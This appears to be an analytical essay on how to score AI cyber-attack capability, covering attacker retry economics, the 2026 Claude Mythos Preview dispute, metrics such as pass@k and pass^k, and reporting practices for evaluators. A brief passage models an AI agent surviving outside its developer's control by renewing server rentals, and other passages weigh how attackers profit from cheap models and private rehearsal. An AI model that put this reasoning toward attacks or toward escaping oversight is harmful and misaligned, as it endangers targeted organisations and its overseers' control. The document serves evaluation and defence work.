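Someone who expects harm can reply that an attacker doesn't need a high success rate. If detection and updates reduce an agent's chance of success from 60% to 1%, a criminal can still attack hundreds of companies and profit from the few that fail to stop the agent. IAPS expects automated attacks to be opportunistic in this way. It describes one attacker who used AI against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026 and compromised hundreds of servers in under two months.

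Retrying on other victims works only if the attacker doesn't care which company it compromises and the targets differ. The attacker also has to survive the failures. A campaign against hundreds of companies may rely on the same servers and AI provider account, and losing those could end all the attacks at once.

The formula for attempts that can end an operation shows how much this matters. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of success, and the criminal has an unlimited supply of companies to attack. If each failure has a 0.1% chance of ending the campaign, the criminal has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once before the campaign ends. That falls to 50% if each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign, and to 9% if each has a 10% chance. The reply therefore holds when a failed attack is much less likely to end the campaign than an attack is to succeed.

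Open-weight models help attackers meet this condition, because no provider can ban someone who runs a model on a private machine. The NCSC says attacks are getting cheaper partly because of cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones.

Events in the second half of 2026 fit the reply reasonably well, though only after a delay. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses were new, and the agency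 thought that basic security measures could have prevented nearly all the attacks. This suggests that attackers have gained more from repeating attacks easily than from being able to defeat strong defences.

The NCSC's observation doesn't measure the total number of attacks, however. Criminals who switch to AI tools would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks even if they attacked no more companies than before.

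### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Both arguments appeared in the 2026 dispute over whether Anthropic had exaggerated the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it described a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. It limited access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their own software first. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

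The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview clearly better at building attacks.

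Part of the disagreement arose because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic released to Glasswing partners in April. Several of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so the results couldn't show much difference between them.

The evidence about finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and a big increase in spending on older models could have produced many of these discoveries. The security company AISLE found that small open models could recognise several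 of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

The most prominent sceptic was the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. This is a fair judgement of the model's value to curl, but it is weaker evidence about the model's ability, because other AI tools had already searched the code and the flaws they found were no longer there. A benchmark with resets would have given every tool the same flaws to find.

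AISLE's result also concerns recognising a flaw, which is usually easier than finding it in a large program. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence about what either model could do, because public models have safeguards, attackers need time to adopt new tools, and companies were fixing flaws unusually fast.

On the other hand, the strongest evidence for a leap comes from a stage where attackers can realistically retry without penalty. Several of the tests behind Mythos Preview's lead measure whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, which an attacker can practise in private. One of them, SCONE-Bench, uses 405 programs that hold money on the Ethereum blockchain and counts a program as exploited if any of eight attempts works. An attacker could rehearse such a theft on a copy of the program and attempt the real theft only after a rehearsal succeeded.

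The evidence supports Anthropic's claim about building attacks, and the sceptics have a good case that older models were already strong at finding flaws. Neither side had much evidence about complete attacks on defended companies. Later models have overtaken Mythos Preview on at least one test of long attacks, CyScenarioBench, where it succeeded in 29.2% of runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59%.

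### Matching the score to the threat

Much of this confusion comes from using one score for several kinds of attack, which differ in what the attacker can repeat and in the consequences of a failure.

| What the attacker has to do | Example | Most useful score |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed once, working in private | Building an attack on a copy of a browser | pass@k, with k set by the attacker's budget |
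| Get into one guarded target | Reading a particular ministry's email | pass@1, or the formula for attempts that can end an operation |
| Get into as many targets as possible | Ransomware attacks on small companies | Expected successes per dollar |
| Succeed every time | Keeping stolen access through every password change | pass^k |

For a guarded target, pass@1 is enough if a single failure would end the operation. If failures would end it only some of the time, testers who can't estimate how often can calculate results for a low and a high probability and publish both.

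For mass attacks, the expected number of successes is

budget ÷ cost per attempt × chance of success

A cheap model can produce more successes per dollar than a better one. The Decoder reports that a range run cost $85 with Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. If computing were the only cost, DeepSeek would need 1/71 of Opus's success rate to match it. But if the attacker also pays $439 for access to each company, the totals are $524 and about $440, and DeepSeek would need 84% of Opus's success rate. A test that counts only tokens could make weak, cheap models look far more useful to criminals than they are.

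Estimates of cost per success are also uncertain because they rest on few runs. IAPS puts the running costs of Mythos Preview at roughly five times those of Opus 4.6, which suggests about $425 for a full-length range run. At a success rate of 3 in 10, each success on The Last Ones would cost about $1,400, but the figure could be anywhere from about $650 to $6,400 over the whole interval for that rate.

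Pass^k is relevant to fewer attacks, but it matters for an agent that tries to survive outside its developer's control. If the agent has to renew its server rental every month and succeeds 95% of the time, it has a 54% chance of completing a year without an interruption. Pass@12 would be almost 100%, so it would be useless for estimating this risk.

Many operations fall under more than one row of the table. A ransomware group may build its attack in private and then use it on hundreds of companies, so each stage needs its own score.

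### What testers could publish

Readers can choose the right score for themselves if testers publish the data behind it. Six items would cover most of the calculations:

| Item | What it allows readers to do |
|---|---|
| Runs and successes for each task | Calculate intervals and see whether the same tasks always fail |
| The pass@k curve, with the token budget per run | Find the score for a realistic number of tries and see whether it is still rising |
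| Alerts, with the time of each one | Estimate how often a defender could have acted before the agent reached its goal |
| Irreversible actions, in failed runs as well as successful ones | Judge what the attacker would have lost and what damage the agent would have done |
| Cost per success, including the cost of failed runs | Estimate how many attacks a given attacker could afford |
| What the testers reset, and when | Decide whether the runs were independent and which real attackers could start again in the same way |

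Some of this is becoming normal practice. AISI plans to report, for different budgets, how reliably models succeed and how hard the tasks they solve are. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends that testers also state rules such as how many answers a model may submit and whether it learns which ones are correct. In AISI's cyber tests, the models learned whether they had completed the task, which a real attacker can't always tell.

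What a result means can depend on when the system was last reset. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by building on progress another model had already made on the same system. If testers don't report this, readers may credit the later model with an attack that it only finished. But a real attacker could also build on someone else's break-in, so the run is still useful evidence for that scenario.

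Alerts and irreversible actions would take the most work to record. A range without defensive tooling, such as The Last Ones, produces no alerts, but testers could install ordinary monitoring software and set it to record alerts without responding to them. Testers would also need to list in advance which changes count as irreversible, such as deleted accounts or exposed passwords, then check the range's final state and logs against that list before each reset.
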